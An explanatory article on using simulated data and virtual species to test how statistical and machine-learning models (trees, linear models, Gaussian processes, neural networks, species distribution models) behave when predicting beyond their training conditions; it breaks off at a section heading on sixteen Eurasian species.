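# Using simulated data to test how predictive models extrapolate

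## What is extrapolation, and why test it on simulated data?

A predictive model uses inputs, such as a place's temperature and rainfall, to estimate an outcome, such as the chance of finding a certain bird there. Researchers fit the model to past cases by adjusting its numbers until its output matches the recorded outcomes, then apply it to cases whose outcome they do not know. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the conditions that the past cases covered. Ecologists extrapolate when they predict where species could live as the climate warms. Climate scientists build machine-learning models from data on the present climate, and *Machine learning for climate physics and simulations* (2024) warns that these may perform badly under higher greenhouse gas concentrations. In both fields, the outcomes needed to check the predictions do not exist yet. Researchers therefore also test extrapolation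 on simulated data. They specify how an invented system behaves, give a model a limited sample from it, and measure how far the model's predictions outside the sampled conditions are from the true outcomes.

A study of black grouse in Switzerland illustrates why researchers test extrapolation on simulated data. In *Predicting to new environments*, Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012) used the same grouse records and six environmental variables to fit two species distribution models, which predict where a species can occur from the environmental conditions at places where people have recorded it. One was a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each variable. The other used boosted regression trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no splits. The two models' maps look much alike for the climate of 2001. For a 2100 scenario in which Switzerland warms by 7.7 °C on average,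 they differ substantially, mainly in places whose conditions have no counterpart in the sample. Zurell et al. found the additive model more plausible because they expect a species to dwindle gradually towards its physiological limits. They based this judgement on ecological theory, since the grouse records could not have supplied it.

### A picture with two variables

Suppose that only temperature and rainfall mattered to the grouse, and that each surveyed place is a dot on a chart with those two variables as its axes. In this example, the dots run from 2 to 12 °C and from 600 to 2,000 mm of rain a year. They form a slanting band because the cold places are high and wet and the warm ones are low and dry. A surface covers the whole chart, including the parts without dots, and its height at each point is the expected number of grouse. This surface is the true response function, the rule that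 gives the expected outcome for every combination of inputs. The experimenter chooses this function in a simulation, whereas nobody has seen it in nature. The band of dots marks the training conditions, which are the region of input values and combinations of values that the data cover.

A valley at 15 °C lies in a novel range, since no surveyed place was that warm. A place with 11 °C and 1,900 mm is a novel combination, since each value is within its surveyed range but the two never occurred together. Zurell and colleagues call the space containing such combinations, inside the rectangle of separate ranges but outside the band, "implied sample space", because anyone who checks the variables one at a time will assume it was sampled.

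The correlation between the inputs can also change from training to prediction, which is called a collinearity shift. For example, temperature and rainfall might have a correlation of −0.8 across the surveyed places and −0.1 across the places where the model must predict. Feng, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, measure the shift as the average absolute difference between the two sets of correlation coefficients. With two inputs there is only one difference, here 0.7. They rightly distinguish collinearity shift from novelty, because either can occur without the other. If every place warms by 3 °C, the correlation stays the same, but the warmest places now lie in a novel range. If the model predicts only for places in the middle of the band of surveyed combinations, the correlation weakens even though no combination is new.

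Definitions of extrapolation differ. *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change* (Chen, Liang and Feng) uses the word only for conditions beyond the ranges in the training data, so the warm, wet place would count as interpolation. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) uses it for every input outside the support of the training inputs (roughly, the region where such data can occur), which also covers novel combinations of values within those ranges. The broader definition is more useful here because the grouse models' predictions differed both beyond the training ranges and at novel combinations within them.

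That boundary is less clear when a model has many inputs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that in high dimensions most new points fall outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point, so ordinary prediction becomes a kind of extrapolation. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) instead proposes a sliding scale based on how far the prediction locations are from the nearest training points. It cautions that when a model lacks important inputs, distance on the map may not correspond to how unfamiliar the values of its available inputs are.

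### Two functions that no data can separate

Take an invented butterfly whose expected number at a site depends on temperature T alone, and let the surveyed sites run from 2 to 12 °C. Here are two candidate truths:

- f(T) = 2T at every temperature;
- g(T) = 2T up to 12 °C, and 48 − 2T above it.

Both functions give 24 butterflies at 12 °C, but at 16 °C f gives 32 and g gives 16. If the counts scatter around both functions in the same way, any count from a site at or below 12 °C is equally probable under f and g. Counts from such sites therefore provide no evidence for one function over the other, no matter how many sites are surveyed or which statistical test is used.

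Even if we allow only smooth functions, which rules out g because it has a kink exactly where the data stop, the data don't determine the value at 16 °C. Consider the function that equals zero up to 12 °C and exp(−1/(T − 12)) above. Adding a multiple of it to f changes nothing up to 12 °C and introduces no kink or jump in any derivative, but the right multiple gives the sum any chosen value at 16 °C.

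*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) describes the general case, in which a second model may agree with the true one on everything observed while its function differs outside the support of the observed data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, point to the same problem in work by Dong and Ma on neural networks that match perfectly on one set of inputs but behave very differently on a wider one. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, conclude that any statistical guarantee in a region without data needs additional assumptions.

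Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual assumptions into three groups. The researcher may assume that one formula, such as a straight line, holds everywhere; that some property of the function, such as always rising or repeating with a fixed period, continues beyond the data; or that a known mechanism, such as a physical law, governs both regions. Their own proposal is of the second kind. In its simplest version, it assumes that the slope outside the data stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside. In the butterfly example, the slope is 2 throughout the training range, so the prediction at 16 °C must be 32, which rules out g. But if g is the true function, the assumption is false and the prediction is twice the true value. The counts up to 12 °C would look the same either way, so they can't reveal the error.

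Shen and Meinshausen describe a partial exception, in which randomness enters before the response rather than after it. Suppose the temperature that the butterflies experience differs at random from the reading at the weather station. Some sites with a reading of 12 °C were then really at 13 or 14 °C, so their counts contain some information about the response at those temperatures. They prove that a method that models the whole distribution of outcomes can use this information to extrapolate, provided the function only rises or only falls. That condition rules out g before any data are considered, and the method also assumes that the randomness enters before the response.

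### When the rule itself changes

So far, the rule linking temperature to butterfly numbers has stayed fixed, and the risk was that a model would extend it wrongly. The rule itself can also change. If a new parasite arrives, sites at 10 °C that used to hold 20 butterflies might hold only 5. A model that was right about 10 °C would then be wrong there, even though it isn't extrapolating. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the inputs covariate shift, and a change in the rule that links inputs to outcomes concept shift.

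Covariate shift and concept shift become hard to tell apart outside the training conditions. The usual measure of concept shift is the average gap between the old rule and the new one. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that no sample can estimate this gap beyond the support of the training inputs, because the training distribution does not determine the old rule there and the gap can take any value. Their replacement pairs new inputs with training inputs, mostly close ones, and compares the outcomes within each pair. Researchers can estimate this, but it measures something slightly different from a change in the rule. For example, pairing a site at 12 °C with one at 16 °C gives a gap of 8 butterflies even if f governs both.

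In real data, the inputs and their relationship to the outcomes usually change together. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) assembled hourly measurements of the carbon and water that pass between ecosystems and the air at 207 sites. In the hardest of its three tests, models must predict the 40 warmest sites from the rest. The inputs differ, as intended, but so does their relationship to the outcomes, because soil and undergrowth affect the exchange and the 13 inputs don't fully capture them. For water loss, the relationship changed markedly even between earlier and later years at the same sites. *FLUXtrapolation* estimates the size of this change only over conditions that training and test sites share. This is sensible, but it leaves the error in truly novel conditions unexplained. A simulation can keep the relationship fixed, so that any error in those conditions comes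 from how the model extends it.

### The four steps of a simulated test

Zurell and colleagues ran a small test alongside their grouse study, and it shows the procedure well.

1. Generate the truth. They invented a virtual species, one whose response to the environment follows a known formula. Its chance of occurring peaks at a moderate temperature and rises with woodland cover.
2. Imitate the sampling. They drew 1,000 places and let chance decide, with the species' true probability at each place, whether an observer finds it. One sample covered all combinations of temperature and woodland. Another covered the full range of each variable but lacked some of the combinations.
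3. Fit the model. They used the same two methods as for the grouse.
4. Compare prediction with truth outside the training conditions. With the complete sample both methods recovered the true response. With the incomplete one they parted ways in the missing combinations, as they had over the grouse, but this time the authors could see which was wrong: the boosted trees, above all in well-wooded places hotter or colder than the species prefers.

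The researchers note that this result does not establish which of the two methods is better in general. They simulated the species with a logistic regression, which is closely related to the additive model and may have favored it. Other experiments use true relationships that are less favorable to the models being tested. *Wrong Model, Right Uncertainty* (2025) uses one that rises until an input reaches 0.875 and then falls, much like g, and draws 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes from it for training. The truth can also be a process-based model instead of a single formula. Such a model computes the outcome from equations for mechanisms such as birth, death and dispersal. The second step can also be expanded into a full observation model, the part of a simulation that imitates how people collect data, including noise, bias and missed records.

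Researchers can test a model on real data held back from training, as Fries and colleagues do, and such tests include complications that nobody has thought to simulate. But held-back data exist only for conditions that already occur somewhere, so the 40 warmest sites cannot reveal a model's error at temperatures that no site has recorded. The records are also imperfect. Rocchini, Tordoni and colleagues (2023) point out in *A quixotic view of spatial bias in modelling the distribution of species* that museum and herbarium collections miss many real occurrences, so an apparent false alarm may be a correct prediction of a plant that nobody noticed. Researchers also cannot adjust the properties of real data as they can with simulated data. Chen and colleagues set the correlation between their simulated training inputs at 3 levels, the collinearity shift at 19 and the novelty of the inputs at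 7, which let them estimate the effect of each separately.

Simulations have revealed faults that years of use on real data did not. *Simulation Tests of Methods in Evolution, Ecology, and Systematics* (Lotterhos, Fitzpatrick and Blackmon, 2022) describes the example of FDIST, a method that searches genomes for signs of local adaptation. Biologists used it widely for about 15 years before four studies tested it on simulated populations with more realistic histories and found that it raised far too many false alarms. The paper also distinguishes evaluation from validation. Evaluation measures how a method behaves where the truth is known, but the method that performs best can still be worse than using no model. Validation establishes whether a method is good enough for a particular job.

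The idea is older than the computer models now mostly used for it. In 1954 Stickel wanted to know how well trapping records capture the movements of small mammals. Stickel ruled a sheet of paper into cells, marked some as traps, and moved a pencil across it at random to represent an animal, then compared the movements implied by the "captures" with the pencil's full track. Later ecologists reinvented the method under names such as "artificial data" and "virtual species", until Damaris Zurell and ten co-authors proposed a common name, the virtual ecologist approach, in a 2010 article that Zurell (2011) reprints in *Integrating dynamic and statistical modelling approaches in order to improve predictions*. The name refers to the simulated observer, which the method includes as well as a simulated species. Studies often gave this observer little attention. In 37 of the 46 that Zurell and her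 co-authors reviewed, the virtual ecologist took a plain subsample and made no errors.

Zurell and co-authors also thought the approach was better at discrediting methods than at corroborating them. A method that fails on simulated data will probably fail on real data, unless two errors happen to cancel, but success on simulated data doesn't guarantee success on real data.

### The models under test

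Seven families of model recur in these experiments. Many of them build in an assumption about what lies beyond the data, whether or not the person fitting the model chose it. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs. A generalised linear model passes that sum through a fixed curve, so the result can be a probability or an expected count. A generalised additive model replaces the straight-line effect of each input with a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits a random part of the data by questions such as "warmer than 9 °C?". Boosted trees, which include boosted regression trees, are fitted in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions, typically one in which similar inputs have similar outcomes, and updates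 it with the data to give a prediction and an uncertainty. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the data.

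## What do common models predict beyond their training data?

How each of these models is built largely determines what it predicts outside its training conditions. Predictions often either stay constant at the last value or continue in a straight line. Which is closer to the truth depends on the true response function and on how far beyond the data the prediction lies.

### A curve that levels off

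Suppose a plant's growth y depends on the fertiliser dose x by the formula y = 10x/(x + 2). Growth rises quickly at first, then levels off towards a ceiling of 10. The training data cover doses from 0 to 4. At x = 4 the curve has a height of 6.67 and a slope of 20/(4 + 2)², or 0.56.

The table compares the truth with four continuations. The first stays at 6.67 for every dose above 4. The second follows the tangent, the straight line that touches the true curve at dose 4. The last two are polynomials (sums of powers of the dose): a quadratic that matches the true curve at doses 0, 2 and 4, and a cubic that matches it at 0, 1, 2 and 4.

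| Dose x | Truth | Constant | Tangent | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.50 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 5.00 | 11.67 |
| 10 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 10.00 | −8.33 | 58.33 |
| 20 | 9.09 | 6.67 | 15.56 | −100.00 | 700.00 |

At a dose of 6, the tangent is off by 0.28 and the constant by 0.83. At 10, the tangent is too high by 1.67 and the constant is too low by the same amount. Beyond 10 the constant is more accurate, and at 20 it is off by 2.42, compared with 6.46 for the tangent. The constant's error can never exceed 3.33 because the true value never exceeds 10, while the tangent's error grows without limit. Testing only at a dose of 6 would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from testing only at 20.

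The two continuations would rank differently if the true relationship were different. If growth rose in a straight line, the tangent would be exactly right at any distance, and the constant would underpredict by more the further it extrapolated. If growth rose to a peak and then declined because too much fertiliser is toxic, the result would depend on where the data stop. If they stop before the peak, both continuations eventually predict too much growth, the tangent far more than the constant. If they stop after the peak, the constant keeps predicting healthy plants even at lethal doses, while the tangent follows the decline for a while and then drops below zero. Growth can't be negative, but setting negative predictions to zero would fix that.

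### Trees, lines and polynomials

A decision tree predicts the average training outcome in each group that its splits create. Every input beyond the last split falls into the same group, so the prediction there is constant. A random forest averages many such constants, so it can never predict more than the largest outcome in its training data. Boosted trees add such constants together, so their prediction is also constant there. With several inputs, the prediction stays constant only as the out-of-range input moves further out. If a place is hotter than any in the training data, the prediction can still change with the amount of woodland there.

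The blog post *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) compares models on data simulated from a straight line. The outcome starts at 3 and rises by 0.3 for each unit of x, plus noise, and the training data cover x from about 1 to 100. At x = 150 the true value is 48. A single tree predicts 31 for every x above 84, and a random forest and boosted trees also stay near 31. Linear regression and a small neural network continue the line.

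Tuning doesn't help tree models extrapolate, because deeper or more numerous trees only make the steps inside the training range finer. Fitting 11 methods to noise-free data from known linear and nonlinear formulas gives the same contrast. The four methods that use trees, and a fifth that averages the nearest training points, predict almost perfectly within the range of training outcomes. Beyond it, their predictions are flat and uncorrelated with the true values, even with optimised settings. Ordinary linear regression, a Gaussian process and a neural network stay close to the true values there.

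A linear model extends its fitted line, or plane if there are several inputs, indefinitely. This is ideal if the true relationship is linear, but any error in the slope causes a prediction error that grows with distance from the training data. Ridge regression, a variant that shrinks the slopes to make them less sensitive to noise, can therefore drift away from the truth even when it is linear. A generalised linear model passes the line through a fixed curve to get its prediction. For counts, this curve is usually an exponential, so if the expected number of butterflies doubles between 8 and 12 °C, it doubles again by 16 °C and again by 20 °C. For probabilities, the curve is S-shaped, so the prediction approaches 0 or 1.

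How a generalised additive model extrapolates depends on the kind of smooth curve it uses. Many use splines, which join short polynomial pieces end to end. A natural spline must also be straight beyond its outermost joins, so it behaves like the tangent in the table. Its slope there depends mainly on the last few data points, so the extrapolation is sensitive to noise in them.

Polynomials have no such limit. Far from the data, the term with the highest power of x outweighs all the others, and its sign determines whether the prediction rises or falls. In the table, the quadratic stays within 0.5 of the truth throughout the training range and the cubic within 0.2, but at x = 20 the quadratic is off by 109 and the cubic by 691. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan and Kronberger (2025) compare unstable extrapolation to Runge's phenomenon, in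 which high-degree polynomials swing widely just inside the edges of the data.

### Gaussian processes and neural networks

A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, the function that it predicts before seeing any data, and adds a correction. The prediction at a new input x is

m(x) + w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …,

where m is the prior mean, x₁, x₂ and so on are the training inputs, the weights w come from the data, and the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. The usual kernels are stationary, meaning that similarity depends only on the separation between two inputs, and it fades to zero as they move apart. Far from all the data every correction vanishes, and only m(x) remains. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) states the same limit for the uncertainty, which grows back to its prior value.

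In the fertiliser example, a natural prior mean for a Gaussian process is the average training outcome, about 4.51 if the doses are evenly spread. The prediction would then rise to 6.67 at the edge of the data and fall back towards 4.51 beyond it, while the true outcome keeps rising. At a dose of 20, this prediction is less accurate than holding the last value. How soon the prediction turns back depends on the kernel's length scale, the distance over which similarity fades, so a Gaussian process can still do well in a test that stays close to the data. Its growing uncertainty is a useful warning, but the prior limits how large that uncertainty can get, and the limit may be too small to reflect the actual error.

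*Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports this return to the mean in predictions for atomic nuclei. With a constant prior mean, the predictions were already drifting back towards it in the extrapolation region. A prior mean based on a standard physical formula for nuclear masses gave accurate predictions and realistic uncertainties, even when half the data served as the test set. Replacing this formula with a neural network of hundreds or thousands of parameters gave poor results. In all these models, the correction to the mean fades in the same way away from the data, so the accuracy of distant predictions depends on the mean.

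Most modern neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. If all the network's inputs grow in fixed proportion, along a ray from the origin, each unit in the first layer eventually either always outputs zero or always passes its input through. Its output is then linear along the ray. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the whole network eventually becomes linear along the ray.

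This argument doesn't establish how soon that happens, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it happens almost immediately. For a two-layer network trained under idealised conditions, including infinite width, they proved that the gap between the network's slope and its final slope shrinks at least in inverse proportion to distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation in those predictions. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, and they extrapolated linear functions well only when the data met a certain condition.

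The condition is that the training inputs lie in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one of them constant, the networks extrapolated badly even when the true function was linear. Linear regression can identify a linear function under a much weaker condition, that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. A network can represent many more functions, so more of them fit the same data. Xu and colleagues connect this with misleading correlations. For example, if the training photographs show camels only in deserts, some directions are missing from the data, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in those directions.

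Networks with S-shaped units behave differently. One such unit, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), stays between −1 and 1, so a weighted sum of tanh units is also bounded and must eventually level off. The small network in the freerangestats example has S-shaped units and continues the line as far as x = 150, but no choice of weights could make it do so forever. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate well when the true function is also a tanh and the training range is wide enough, but badly on the other functions they tried.

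The same limit applies to the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. At every step, its output is the product of a sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1, and a tanh of the memory. Extreme inputs push these functions onto their flat ends, where further changes in the input have almost no effect. The final prediction therefore saturates at a level that depends on the weights and, unlike a tree's, need not be the last training value.

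Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that when deep networks take thousands of input values, such as the pixels of a photograph, their predictions on unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant. Many researchers had expected erratic and overconfident predictions. The constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without looking at the input. If the network predicts a quantity and training minimises squared error, this best prediction is the average training outcome. If the network assigns images to classes, it is the share of each class in the training data.

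Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple model to distinguish its items from the training items. The more easily this model could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. They also traced the cause in networks for recognising digits and small photographs. Training tunes each layer's weights to a limited set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal from the input weakens from layer to layer and the output depends mostly on the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever its input. Without that signal, the biases gave almost exactly the best constant.

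Xu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues moved away from the training data in different ways, which could explain why the former found straight lines and the latter found a drift towards a constant. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger and larger. Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or replaced photographs with sketches, all of which keep pixel values within their usual bounds. They also limited the size of the inputs in their theoretical analysis. The drift has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, and Kang and colleagues say that they cannot yet predict exactly when it will occur.

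The best constant is a cautious prediction but not an accurate one, so it helps only when caution is useful. In one experiment, the network estimated the reward for each possible answer and for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. Someone who cannot see the image should abstain unless one class makes up more than 80% of the data. A network whose predictions move towards the best constant will therefore tend to abstain on unfamiliar images. For the fertiliser dose, abstaining is not an option, and the best constant, 4.51, is too low.

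### A missing corner of combinations

In most of these examples, an input moves beyond its own range. In the virtual-species test by Zurell and colleagues, the training data instead lacked some combinations of temperature and woodland. For those combinations, the additive model continued its fitted trend, while the boosted trees kept the value from the last sampled point, which explains their errors there.

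Neither model included interactions, so each added an effect of temperature to an effect of woodland. Zurell and colleagues report that more complex trees extrapolated similarly. An additive model can predict correctly for combinations of temperature and woodland missing from the data if the true effects also add up, because it can learn each effect from places where data exist. But if woodland mattered only in hot places, and those places were missing, the model's predictions there would be wrong but just as smooth.

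The partial dependence plot, the usual way of inspecting a fitted model, did not reveal the boosted trees' error. It shows how the prediction changes with one input, averaged over the other inputs. The boosted trees were reasonably accurate at average woodland, so their temperature curve looked fine. Their large errors were at high woodland, which the plot does not show separately.

Zurell and colleagues proposed "inflated" response curves as a remedy. These repeat the temperature curve for every combination of the other inputs' minimum, maximum, mean, median and quartiles, and mark the stretches that have no data. The number of curves grows quickly with the number of variables. The grouse models have six variables, which gives 6⁵, or 7,776, curves for each variable, so the researchers drew a representative 150. These clearly showed that the two grouse models diverged at high temperatures,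 which the conventional plots had not shown.

They also simulated a species whose niche, the set of conditions in which it can live, ends exactly where the sampled conditions end. The models made similar errors, although the sample covered every condition in which the species could live. The sample included no places beyond the limit, so it contained no absences to show that the species stops there. *Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models by limited environmental ranges* (2013) used another virtual species and two real cases, and found that all the algorithms it examined produced biologically unrealistic responses beyond the range of their training data.

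### Truncation, clamping and free extrapolation

Researchers can override a model's default behaviour at the edge of the data. *The Big Caveat*, a course page by the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, lists three options for species distribution models and leaves the choice to the user. Truncation treats everything outside the training range as unsuitable. Clamping holds the prediction at its value at the edge of that range. Free extrapolation continues the fitted curve.

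Clamping changes a model's inputs before it predicts. If the training data end at 12 °C, the software replaces 15 °C with 12 °C. This makes little difference to a tree, whose predictions are already constant beyond the training range, but it stops a polynomial from diverging. Because clamping treats each input separately, it doesn't change new combinations of values that are each within their own training range. The inputs for the grouse site with 11 °C and 1,900 mm of rain would stay the same, as would those for every place in the missing corner of the virtual species' sample.

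Clamping may not be a safe compromise between the other two options. Anderson (2013), in *A framework for using niche models to estimate impacts of climate change*, explains that the effect of each option depends on the shape of the curve where the data end. If suitability has already fallen close to zero there, and the species has a single preferred range, all three options give much the same result. If suitability is high but falling, free extrapolation continues the decline, while clamping holds suitability at its last value. For example, if the data end at 12 °C and a bird is still common there, a clamped model would predict that it is equally common at 20 or 30 °C. The most dangerous case is a curve that is still rising where the data end, because the data don't show where it peaks. Anderson asks researchers to report which option they used, plot the extrapolated part of the curve and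 map the places it affects.

With *Extrapolation strategy matters when transferring ecological niche models*, Pinilla-Buitrago, Kass and Anderson (2026) published code that applies clamped, unconstrained and custom extrapolation to the same models, which makes the choice of strategy easier to examine. They fit models of the black-eared mouse of Mexico to the present climate, using the temperatures of the warmest and coldest months and the rainfall of the wettest and driest. They then project the models onto two simulations of the climate about 21,000 years ago, during the last ice age. One plot shows the clamped and unconstrained ends of each response curve. Another shows how common each value of a climate variable is in the training area and in the prediction area. Both plots matter, because a curve that extrapolates badly has little effect on the predictions if few places have climates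 outside the training range.

Such a comparison can show how strongly a map depends on the extrapolation setting, but choosing the right setting requires knowledge of the species. In the talk abstract *Strategies for extrapolating with biodiversity models*, Kass (2026) also recommends tuning the complexity of machine-learning models, because models that fit the current data too closely transfer less accurately.

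### Models given the right form

The errors in the fertiliser example come from continuing a curve with the wrong shape. A researcher who knows that growth follows y = ax/(x + b) needs only two exact measurements to find a = 10 and b = 2, and can then predict growth correctly at every dose.

A slightly wrong formula can be hard to detect. The curve y = 7.5(1 − 3^(−x/2)) starts at zero and levels off, like the true curve, and matches it at doses 2 and 4. It stays within about 0.2 of the truth over the whole training range, so the two would be hard to tell apart with moderately noisy data. But its ceiling is 7.5 rather than 10, because the height of the ceiling comes from the choice of formula. At x = 20 its error is 1.59, which is smaller than that of any continuation in the table because levelling off is the right general shape.

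Symbolic regression tries to find the formula behind the data. It combines operations such as addition, division, logarithm and sine into thousands of candidate formulas, keeps those that fit well and recombines them. Ramlan and Kronberger warn that combining operations this freely often leads to extreme predictions outside the training data. For example, a formula can fit the training data well but divide by something that approaches zero outside their range. They describe earlier work in which Kronberger and others restricted the search to formulas with a known property, such as always rising. This improved predictions beyond the training set, especially with noisy data.

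One proposed remedy is to have one model generate artificial data for thinly covered regions and train a second model on the enlarged dataset. The results were mixed. On one dataset, artificial data from a symbolic formula reduced a random forest's error in those regions by 13% but increased a neural network's by 73%. The "extrapolation" regions were the most sparsely covered tenth of the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about conditions with no data at all.

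*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) cites evidence that models with the functional form built in extrapolate better than ordinary neural networks. One example is the equation learner, a neural network whose units perform operations such as multiplication or sine, so that the trained network can be written out as a formula. This helps only if the operations include those in the true function. Xu and colleagues found the same limit with units that square their input. Networks with two layers of these units extrapolated a quadratic function well, but networks with four did not, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers.

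The choice of inputs can also determine the form of a model's predictions outside its training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) trains a network of tanh units on the sine function from −π to π. The polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9! stays within 0.01 of the sine on that interval, but at 2π the sine is zero and the polynomial is 11.9. The tanh network can't follow either function indefinitely, because its output must level off. Replacing x with its position on a circle makes the network's predictions repeat, which assumes that the real process repeats too. Climate scientists rescale temperature and humidity for a similar reason.

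Graph neural networks work on networks of points and links, such as road maps, and some can find shortest routes on maps much larger than those in their training data. The shortest distance to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the connecting road, then taking the smallest sum. Xu and colleagues argue that if the architecture itself performs the nonlinear step of taking the minimum, the ReLU parts have to learn only the addition, which is linear and which they extrapolate well. Their experiments supported this for shortest paths and two other tasks.

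Training penalises a physics-informed neural network for missing the data and for violating a known physical law at many chosen points. The law is a target during training, not a fixed part of the network, so nothing enforces it in regions without such points. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions* cites several studies in which these networks extrapolated poorly despite having the right equations.

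Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, tested such a network and an LSTM that processes sequences in both directions on a problem with an exact solution. A metre-long rod starts at 20 °C. One end then jumps to 80 °C while the other stays at 20 °C, and heat spreads along the rod. The training data cover 100 to 900 seconds after the jump. The table gives the accuracy at two moments just outside this window, measured as R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average temperature.

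| Model | R² at 90 s | R² at 910 s |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, standard | 0.818 | 0.988 |
| LSTM, physics-guided | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Physics-informed network, standard | 0.604 | 0.969 |
| Physics-informed network, modified | 0.9997 | 0.99995 |

Predicting backward in time is harder because heat flow smooths out small errors along with the sharp features of the temperature profile, and reversing it makes those errors grow. A ripple with 50 half-waves along the rod becomes about 12 times larger going back from 100 to 90 seconds.

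Yadav and colleagues adapted both models to this physics. Heat penetrates the rod in proportion to the square root of time, so they gave the LSTM the square root of time as its input. They made errors near the ends of the rod count up to six times as much in training, and blended each new prediction with the previous one to slow the buildup of errors. For the physics-informed network, they used the logarithm of time and built the two end temperatures into its formula so they are always exact. They also extended, in stages, the region where they checked the equation during training. After these changes, both models were much more accurate at 90 seconds.

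It is less clear how much of this is extrapolation. The modified physics-informed network had no temperature data from before 100 seconds, but its training enforced the heat equation there and the starting temperature at time zero. Together with the end temperatures, these determine the whole solution, so the network was solving a known equation in that region. The LSTM had no such constraints. However, Yadav and colleagues describe adjusting the settings of their extrapolation procedure until predictions just outside the window matched the exact solution, although elsewhere they say they used the solution only for evaluation. If they did make this adjustment, those points are not an independent test.

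The predictions also stay close to the data. The guided LSTM still reached an R² of 0.964 at 60 seconds and 0.985 at 1,200 seconds. The rod needs about 50,000 seconds to reach its final state, in which the temperature rises evenly from one end to the other.

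## Can species distribution models find an invented species in a new climate?

In the fertiliser example, only one input went beyond the range of the training data, but species distribution models usually combine several climate variables. To test these models, ecologists place a virtual species on maps of real climates and check whether a model correctly predicts where it occurs in regions or decades that the training data did not cover.

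### How to make a virtual species

Meynard, Leroy and Kaplan (2019), in *Testing methods in species distribution modelling using virtual species*, describe how to simulate a species and a survey of it. The ecologist chooses a formula for how well each combination of conditions suits the species, applies it to every cell of a map, converts suitability into presence or absence, and then samples the result as a field survey would. The map can be real, with realistic correlations between climate variables, or invented, so that the ecologist can control those correlations.

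Suppose an invented bird depends on the mean temperature T, in °C, and the yearly rainfall R, in metres. Its suitability p might follow a logistic formula, which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = 2 − 0.25(T − 10)² − (R − 1)².

The bird does best at 10 °C and 1 m of rain, and suitability falls off in every direction from there.

| Conditions | z | Suitability p |
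|---|---|---|
| 10 °C, 1 m of rain | 2 | 0.88 |
| 12 °C, 1 m | 1 | 0.73 |
| 12 °C, 2 m | 0 | 0.50 |
| 14 °C, 1 m | −2 | 0.12 |

These numbers can be turned into presences with a threshold or a random draw. With a threshold of 0.6, the bird lives in every cell with 12 °C and 1 m of rain, and in no cell with 14 °C. With a random draw in each cell, using p as the probability of presence, the bird occupies about 73 of every 100 cells at 12 °C and 1 m of rain, and about 12 of every 100 at 14 °C and 1 m.

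The threshold discards most of the formula, because the true probability of finding the bird is now 0 on one side of a line and 1 on the other, whatever the original curve looked like. Meynard and colleagues found that most virtual-species studies use thresholds, and that some then compare a model's predictions with the original smooth curve, which no longer describes the species. Abrupt limits are also easier to predict than gradual ones. A random draw preserves the gradual curve, but then no model can get every cell right. Even someone who knew p exactly and predicted presence at 12 °C and 1 m would be wrong in about 27 out of 100 cells.

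Such choices can determine which model performs best. Meynard and colleagues describe a dispute over Maxent, a popular machine-learning program that compares places where people have recorded a species with a random sample of all places, called the background. In one simulation study, Maxent often beat generalised linear models in conditions that should have favoured the linear models. Other researchers reran the study's code and found that its virtual species happened to occupy about half the map, the special case in which Maxent's output matches the true probability that the species is present. When they changed that proportion and gave the linear models comparable protection against overfitting, the linear models did better.

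Most studies start from the formula, which can scatter a species over several continents. To get more compact ranges, Santini, Benítez-López and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the reliability of species distribution projections in climate change research*, instead first picked a random study area for each of 50 species, then derived the species' tolerances from the climate there.

### Sixteen species in Eurasia

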